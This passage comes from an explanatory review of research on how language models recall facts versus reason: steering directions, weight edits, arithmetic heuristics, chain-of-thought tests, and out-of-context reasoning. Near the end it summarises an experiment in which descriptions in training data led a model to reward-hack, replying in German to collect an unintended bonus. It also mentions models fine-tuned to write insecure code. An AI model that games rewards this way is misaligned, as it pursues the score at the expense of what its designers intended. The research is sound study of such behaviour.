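| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

Separate parts for recall and reasoning would produce this pattern, but a 15% drop is only four or five questions out of 30. Some of the reasoning questions also may not require reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, which it could answer by association. The locations don't fit a simple division either. Fartale and colleagues place recall mainly in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the later ones, but layers 1 and 2 are among the three layers they consistently classified as reasoning layers.

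*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports a larger effect from a smaller change. Removing a single attention head from the final layer of Qwen3-8B usually made little difference to accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but for certain heads it cut accuracy by about 60 points. Heads this close to the output could, however, matter for writing any long answer, so the result doesn't show that they specialise in reasoning.

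### A direction between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argue that one direction in a model's internal state controls how much the model relies on reasoning or on memory.

To find the direction, they gave a model many questions that call for reasoning and many that call for memory. They recorded the internal state h at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

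r = (average h on reasoning questions) − (average h on memory questions)

The questions came from several benchmarks, including GSM8K for reasoning and PopQA, a set of factual questions, for memory. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supplied both kinds. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split them at 0.5.

They could then push the model along the direction while it answered:

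h′ = h + αr

A positive α makes the state more like the average state for reasoning questions, and a negative α makes it more like the average for memory questions. Suppose the state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on reasoning questions and (1, 1) on memory questions. Then r is (2, 0), and adding half of it to a state of (1.5, 4) gives (2.5, 4), changing only the first number.

Hong and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on six sets of questions, using a positive α for reasoning and a negative one for memory. Scores rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was 15.5 points, for Gemma 2 9B on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, but the median was only 2.2 points. Llama 3 8B improved from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA. They had tuned α on separate validation questions, so an arbitrary α would not necessarily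 produce the same gains.

As α became more negative, scores on the memory half of MMLU-Pro rose steadily, while scores on mathematics eventually fell. They fell further on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. A slightly negative α improved GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and could partly answer them from memory. If so, the direction affects how a model solves a problem, not only which subjects it does well in.

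Another result is less persuasive. They selected 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction didn't match GPT-4o's score. After they shifted the model's state to the matching side, it answered 21% correctly. But the score had started at zero, so even an unhelpful change to the state could only have raised it.

### What the direction tracks

Reasoning questions tend to be about mathematics and contain numbers, while memory questions tend to contain names, so the direction might reflect a question's topic or format instead of the kind of thinking it requires.

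Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separated the two groups across subjects, question formats and languages. Within MMLU-Pro, which uses a single format, a question's position along the direction also had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's score of 0.84 for Llama and 0.75 for Mistral. But topic could influence both measures, since a physics question is more likely than a history question to need a calculation.

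Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined this problem in a model with 0.6 billion weights. In an initial comparison of mathematics problems with factual questions, a classifier given only each question's length was right about 96.5% of the time. Nabi then built a set of 400 questions in which the two groups had similar lengths, and compared several ways of telling them apart.

| Information used | Accuracy |
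|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% |
| Words in the question | 96.0% |
| Position along one internal direction | 99.8% |
| All 1,024 numbers in the internal state | 99.8% |

This confirms part of the original claim, because a single direction did as well as the full internal state. But a classifier given only the words sorted only 15 fewer of the 400 questions correctly than the direction did, so vocabulary could account for most of the direction's success.

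Nabi also compared the model with a publicly released version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The new model's internal state separated the two groups just as well, but along a different direction, whose cosine similarity to the old one averaged 0.45. Developers who want to use such a direction during training may therefore need to remeasure it repeatedly. Nabi did not steer either model, so the evidence that the direction affects answers still comes from Hong and colleagues.

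Even a direction that did not depend on vocabulary might reflect the type of question rather than how the model answers it. Hong and colleagues measured the direction before the model had written anything. "What is 7 × 3?", for example, is a calculation problem, but a model has probably stored the answer. A stronger test would compare problems the model had memorised with problems of the same kind and wording that it had to work out. The comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic comes closest to this.

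A network can also contain information that researchers can read but can't use to improve its reasoning. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million weights on puzzles in which it had to combine six numbers to reach a target, such as 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. The model wrote out its search, including dead ends. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state near the end of the search ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Yet pushing the model towards "correct" did not consistently help, even along directions optimised to make correct answers more likely. Their model was tiny and they studied a different property from Hong and colleagues, so this doesn't contradict the steering results, but it does mean that Nabi's near-perfect classification is not evidence of control.

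### Removing the weights that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed a network's weights instead of its internal state. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they looked for weights that matter a great deal to a few texts and hardly at all to the rest.

They used the *curvature* of the loss, which also appears in influence functions. If the weights move a small distance d in one direction from their trained values, the loss rises by about

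½ × c × d²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, even a small change to the relevant weights can spoil its recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high.

Weights that serve one memorised passage look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, even if the curvature is high for that passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage and zero for 99,999 others. Its average is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 2 for every text, but its average is then 2, so weights that many texts share look more curved on average.

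The researchers divided the weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks into components. Each component responds to one pattern in the block's input and produces one pattern in its output. They estimated its average curvature as

(strength of the input pattern) × (sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern)

with both quantities averaged over about 20 million tokens. They kept the components with the highest products until these made up 60% of the total, and set the others to zero. They did this in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, after testing which layers worked best for suppressing memorised text.

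| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all the memorised passages in the test word for word. Afterwards, it completed 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. The edit also made it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

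The two rows on factual questions make the cleanest comparison. Both tasks require the model to understand a question and answer with a fact, but in one the fact comes from the model's weights and in the other from the prompt. The edit did much more harm when the fact had to come from the weights.

It also barely changed accuracy for common kinds of stored fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced it by 78% for the chief executives of companies. Many texts mention the largest cities, so the weights that store those facts may be useful often enough to count as shared.

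The logical reasoning scores need some caution because some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will still be right half the time. Merullo and colleagues also did not find a set of weights whose removal harmed logic and spared recitation. The results show that logic can survive damage that nearly eliminates recitation, but not that the two use separate systems.

The surprising result is in mathematics. One problem asks for the total number of sheep if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model could still plan the solution. It wrote the same steps as the original and found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

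### Arithmetic built from small rules

One explanation is that the model had memorised many sums, and the edit removed some of them. Another is that it calculates using weights that each help with only a narrow range of numbers. Research on the internal steps of arithmetic supports the second explanation.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards then build up the answer at that position. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5% of the layer's total) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

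The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular pattern of digits, to the remainder when one number is divided by another, or to two equal numbers.

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. In this invented example, each of three rules adds one point to certain numbers.

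| Rule | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, gets the highest total, although the network has not stored "226 − 68 = 158" anywhere. The same rules help with thousands of other subtractions.

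To check that the model uses such rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems covered by that rule, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other rules also favoured the right answer. When the model made mistakes with no neurons switched off, the relevant neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less on average, though there were no fewer of them than usual.

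Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. One reason may be how these models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 999 as a single token, so it can't easily work through the digits one by one as people do on paper. Models that give each digit its own token might calculate differently.

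Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more organised version of the same idea. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which researchers swapped Texas for California, two paths work on a sum at the same time. For 36 + 59, they proceed roughly as follows:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and finds that the sum is near 92.
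- The other path finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and finds that the sum ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the estimate already indicates the right ten. The estimate only needs to be less than 5 away from the true sum.

The last-digit path is a form of retrieval. It works like a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. Combined with a rough estimate of the sum, this small table can replace a table of all 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

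Claude also uses the same entries outside plain sums. The entry for 6 and 9 becomes active when the model predicts the year of an academic citation in which the journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the model looks up the sum 9 and then uses it in the multiplication, so a retrieved result can be an intermediate step in a longer calculation.

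Llama models also appear to reuse their rules across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found a common group of neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But these neurons help to produce the answer, so copying their activity may simply have transferred the answer. The overlap between formats is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but the corrections are weaker evidence about why the model failed.

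Researchers still disagree about whether to call the methods models use for arithmetic heuristics or algorithms. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts studies that find heuristics with studies that find structured algorithms, including the work on Claude, and notes that nobody has yet unified the two sets of findings. The disagreement is partly about wording. Claude's two paths form a method that works for many sums, so "algorithm" seems fair, but each path relies on narrow pieces of stored knowledge, as a bag of heuristics does.

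### Two systems, a continuum or reasoning assembled from retrieval

Arithmetic follows general rules but gets worse after an edit that targets memorised text, which is hard to explain if recall and reasoning are two separate systems. A continuum fits better. In Merullo and colleagues' results, tasks range from recitation to logic, with others in between, and Hong and colleagues found that programming problems, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the middle of their direction. But a continuum describes the order of the tasks without explaining it.

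One possible explanation is that models reason by retrieving and combining stored knowledge. A rule about results between 150 and 180 is useful for few texts, so it looks flat on average and the edit may remove it. Addition depends on many such rules, so it becomes unreliable when they are lost. Logic problems that state their premises and factual questions that come with the relevant text need less stored detail. On this account, a task's vulnerability to the edit depends on how much narrow, precise knowledge it draws from the weights, not on whether it is called recall or reasoning.

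This explanation best fits the evidence from arithmetic, but it doesn't mean that all reasoning is lookup. The edited model could still plan the sheep problem and follow logical rules, and it did so with weights that many kinds of text share. Merullo and colleagues also caution that the fragile weights might contain precise and sophisticated machinery that few texts need. Researchers could distinguish such machinery from a collection of small rules by checking whether the edit removes the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues' method identifies, and whether the resulting errors occur on the sums those neurons cover.

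## Reasoning written out in a chain of thought

When a model writes down the bridge entity, a two-hop question becomes two single lookups. Once the text contains "John Lennon", it no longer matters how late the first lookup finished or what form its result took. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in transformers trained on examples with written steps. They generalised on the kind of combined-fact data on which other transformers had failed to generalise.

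A model that writes out its steps still has to choose them. The "Imagine" question includes both relations, so the model only has to follow the wording. In a mathematics problem, the model usually has to work out which operation comes first. A model trained on thousands of worked solutions could write lines that resemble them without working out whether those lines apply to the problem.

The written steps may also have no effect on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers corrupted or removed steps and the final answer often stayed the same. In those cases the text looked like compositional reasoning, but the model reached its answer some other way.

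### Two operations on short strings

Zhao, Tan and their co-authors argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. To know exactly what each model was trained on, they used artificial data made from strings of two to six letters and two operations on those strings. The first operation, f₁, shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

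Researchers trained small models from scratch on two-step problems, with the intermediate string written out. The models solved every problem that used a pair of operations seen in training. When training covered three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, the models got the whole chain right only 0.01% of the time.

The models' errors look like imitation of their training examples. One model, trained only on f₁ followed by f₂, had to apply f₁ twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied f₂ as it had in training and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because f₁ moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and doing this twice restores the original letter. In another test, models trained on f₁ followed by f₂ had to apply them in the reverse order. All their answers were right, but all their intermediate strings were wrong, because they had kept to the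 old order, which gives the same result with these two operations. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same test with an operation for which the order does matter, the models got nothing right.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on all strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length.

The blogger Sean Goedecke objected that these results came from a model with about 600,000 weights. He suggested that a model this small might be able to apply operations in sequence but not to break a sequence into its parts, and he doubted that the findings would hold for models with billions of weights. Zhao and colleagues have since reported the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and in two pretrained models that they fine-tuned on the artificial problems. The table shows how often the fine-tuned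 models got the whole chain right.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.3% |
| Familiar pairs, with 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |

Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, but narrow training might. Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, so a model can learn each pair as a separate routine and gains little from learning the individual operations. Wang and colleagues' transformers did learn to combine facts in new ways when their training questions contained enough different combinations. The fine-tuned models also went through about 3 million examples (24,000 training updates of 128 examples each). In the experiments that tested different numbers of steps, every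 training example had exactly two steps, so the models never saw f₁ used alone. Their failure on one-step problems may be an artifact of that training.

Some of the other tests were close to impossible. In two of the four main conditions, the test used an operation that had never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned what f₂ meant. The noise sometimes replaced a letter or an operation with a meaningless token, which removed information needed for the answer.

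Fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the missing material was enough for the models to start handling it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of material familiar to the models. But the models may already have learned most of what they needed, as GPT-4 apparently had for addition in base 8.

The paper also offers a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

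- R_test is the expected error on test questions, and R_train is the average error on the training examples.
- B is the largest possible error on one question.
- Δ measures how much the training and test questions differ, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap).
- n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound doesn't hold.

This formula sets an upper limit on the error, and the limit rises as the questions become less familiar. If no test question could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The formula is then consistent with anything from perfect answers to complete failure, so it can't show that written reasoning must fail on new problems.

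The experiments show that a model can write a plausible chain of thought by copying the form of its training examples, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. They provide much weaker evidence about models trained on many kinds of reasoning.

### Puzzles with too many moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested large commercial models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

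On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a higher difficulty. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models' only problem was finding the right method.

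*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which a human author wrote largely with Claude Opus, replied that the tests had confused reasoning with typing. It made three main objections:

- **Output limits.** A tower of N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model can run out of space before it finishes the list.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, no solution exists for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, but the grading still counted these cases as failures.
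- **A poor measure of difficulty.** The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but they follow a simple rule. A river crossing needs fewer moves but more search.

The second objection invalidates part of the evidence. The first is only partly convincing, because accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000.

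A small error rate per move can explain much of the collapse without assuming either side's larger claim. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will get all 1,023 moves right in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will almost never succeed. People working without paper would probably fail too, and that wouldn't show that they can't reason.

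The reply also reported that models could write a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle. This shows that they can state the method compactly, but it is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could retrieve the whole program. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how reliably the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures than of how they found those procedures.

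### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can reward the final answer without prescribing the steps, so it could lead a model to combinations of steps that appear in no document. But it can reward only what the model produces, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, examined this limit by letting models try each problem many times. Trained models did better than the original models on a single attempt. With many attempts per problem, the original models caught up and often solved more. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it will succeed at least once with a probability of

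1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 80% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result from Zhao and colleagues on a similar task. They first taught a model single operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to solve new pairs and longer combinations that were not in its training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions did not have this effect, so how a model is trained greatly affects what it learns about combining operations.

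Rewarding a model for separate skills doesn't seem to be enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but no training problem required both skills in a pair. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the separate skills but mostly failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the individual skills. These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' because their model was rewarded for combining operations.

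*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with them. It used chains of calculations in which each part needs the result of the one before. All the models could do the individual parts, and they were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Models whose earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples improved substantially, while those without such examples didn't improve at all. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

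The length of the practice problems might explain the difference. A model that has never joined two parts may almost never complete a chain of three by chance, so training would have few or no correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues began with two-part problems, which a model is more likely to solve occasionally by chance. Repeating the experiment in *Select and Improve* with two-part problems in the reinforcement learning stage would test this explanation.

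Researchers also disagree about how to prepare a model for this training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) recommends first teaching two skills separately, recalling facts from memory and using facts from the prompt. After reinforcement learning on problems that needed both, a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 37% on the paper's zero-shot test of how well the skills extend to unfamiliar cases. Fine-tuning directly on combined examples worked better on problems similar to the training ones but worse on that test.

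Kong, Liu and Chen (2026) instead found in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that models generalised better from complete solutions than from isolated parts. They recommend fine-tuning on solutions that together cover all the parts, then using reinforcement learning on combinations of parts that those solutions left out.

Reinforcement learning can thus add new combinations, at least in small models and artificial tasks, if the model already has the parts and sometimes joins them successfully. Yue and colleagues' finding may apply when training doesn't meet those conditions, or when the original model could already make the necessary combinations.

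### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), in about 60 hours of work. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The model couldn't have retrieved a new attack whole, but it could have retrieved the existing techniques that the attack drew on.

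HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism, could use it for an attack. They had not established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one and turned it into a working attack. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

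Mythos could therefore have retrieved the known theorem about symmetries, and it had reviewed the literature extensively, but the symmetry and the attack built on it were new. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, says that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Leiden University, which helped develop HAWK, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

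The experimenter had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

In another experiment, Mythos seems to have given up early because of a familiar opinion. Anthropic asked it to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At the end of its first runs, the model wrote that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and that nothing easy was left to find. It could have picked up this view from almost any text on the subject. After researchers told it to look for new ideas, it found a way to avoid guessing among 256 values at one stage of the attack, which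 made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster.

Anthropic published the chain of thought that led to this idea. In it, the model reviews earlier findings, proposes and rejects several mathematical transforms, settles on one, and tests it mathematically and by computation. This process also fits Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning, which requires the next step and the stopping point to depend on earlier results.

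### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero. Its truth gives mathematicians the best possible bounds on the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof were correct.

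The work started from an old proof by Stepanov of a similar statement for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers in many ways. The proof depends on counting certain zeros several times over, and the whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested how many times to repeat a known construction, the theta lift, to imitate the missing step. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge found astonishing.

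The proof draws on a great deal of published mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein is preparing a guide to the argument that includes a census of the published results it relies on (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported a smaller advance that also built on decades of research. An unreleased version of Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of the function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

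It is hard to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill in guiding AI systems and access to better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed. Expert guidance can't explain every recent result, though. According to Torres, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

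These discoveries were also checked automatically. Lean rejects any invalid step, and running the code that attacks HAWK shows whether it recovers the key. A model that proposes steps by analogy with familiar arguments, and is often wrong, can still arrive at a valid proof if a checker catches the errors. The discoveries are therefore strong evidence that models with tools can combine known methods in new ways, but weaker evidence that any particular step in a chain of thought is sound when nothing checks it.

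They also create a problem for the claim that written reasoning works only close to the training data. If "close" includes anything someone could build from published techniques, then a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close, and the claim no longer predicts failure on new problems. If it includes only arguments much like those the model has seen, the proof is a counterexample.

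## Facts learned in training that change behaviour

A fact learned in training can change what a model does even when nobody asks about it. Suppose a model has learned from news reports that a company's chatbot replies in German. If a user addresses the model as that company's chatbot, it might reply in German, although the prompt doesn't mention languages.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines *out-of-context reasoning* as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the text the model is processing. This reasoning could happen in the forward pass or during training. Answering a two-hop trivia question without writing out the steps meets the definition. The chatbot example differs because the conclusion shows in the model's behaviour, and no question indicates which fact to look up. Evans concedes that researchers often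 can't be sure whether a model reasoned or memorised.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's telephone code. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots responding. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot would, without a chain of thought.

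When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 averaged at most 6% across the seven tasks. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the automatic grading. When they instead used 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots carrying out their described tasks also helped, but only when the training data also included the paraphrases.

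Many of the failures occurred because the models had trouble acting on the descriptions rather than remembering them. Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at acting on it. Some tasks also required other knowledge, such as the telephone code for Zimbabwe.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin and another that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to combine them. The best model averaged 9% across seven tasks, a score a model could get by doing one task correctly 63% of the time and failing the others. The researchers base their argument that models combined the documents on the German task, which GPT-3 models performed correctly on most questions with one of the prompts.

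Both facts were invented, so even this partial success seems to conflict with the failure to link Russ to his spouse's birthplace. Varied wording may explain the difference. Some paraphrases name the chatbot before its task and others after it, which could teach the network to use the name as both an input and an output.

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) found that statements in training data influenced models' predictions even when they conflicted with the pattern in the examples. A simpler explanation for such results, that a word in the prompt triggers a memorised statement containing the same word, couldn't account for this effect. The effect grew only slightly with model size.

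Berglund and colleagues also showed that a description can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. They used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA 7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R = s + 10g

Here s measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and g is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 updates, models trained on the Pangolin documents replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of about 9.2. Models trained without them never learned to earn the German bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94. The documents had apparently made German replies likely enough for the reward to reinforce them.

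### An unnamed city and an unnamed function

The chatbot documents stated each fact outright. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, instead tested whether a model could infer a fact that no training document stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That puts it on a circle around Sydney, and a few more distances identify it as Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no close neighbour could reveal the answer.

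After training on about 5,000 examples per place, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

In another task, the models learned 19 arithmetic functions with random names from examples that each gave one input and its output. They could then write Python definitions for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. They could also work out the input from an output, although the training examples only went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the models could already invert simple functions.

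The models were much worse at applying one learned function to the result of another. They beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though training had included such combinations of other functions. The baseline was how often a model gave the right answer when the prompt named the wrong function, so it accounts for lucky guesses.

The models also did poorly when they had no name to attach to what they learned. In one task, each training example used one of two unnamed functions, chosen at random. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They usually couldn't identify the two functions from a list of five, though they did better than the baseline.

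The fine-tuned models probably learned each city's identity during training, rather than memorising the examples and working out the city only when asked about it. To test whether GPT-3.5 could work out the answers from the examples when asked, the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt and asked the same questions without allowing written reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the cities.

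### When one added vector is enough

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what fine-tuning changes inside the network. The researchers used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, without labelling the options as risky or safe. Earlier work had found that models trained this way can describe themselves as risky or cautious.

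This looks like an inference from one's own choices to one's character. But when the researchers put the additional weights in a single layer, the weights did almost the same thing to every internal state:

h′ = h + v

Here h is the state before the change and v is a vector with nearly the same direction at every token. The direction was the same for a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be safe, the logit lens showed that v raised the scores of words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues then trained v directly, without the additional weights, and the model described itself just as accurately.

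A vector that makes the concept of risk more prominent can lead the model both to choose risky options and to describe itself as risky. The model doesn't have to infer this description from its choices, so in this report's terms the description is closer to association than to compositional reasoning.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this result to other behaviours. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, 85% of its answers about its own code were accurate. With a directly trained vector, the figure was 87%. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced few accurate descriptions. The models had therefore not acquired a general ability to observe their own behaviour.

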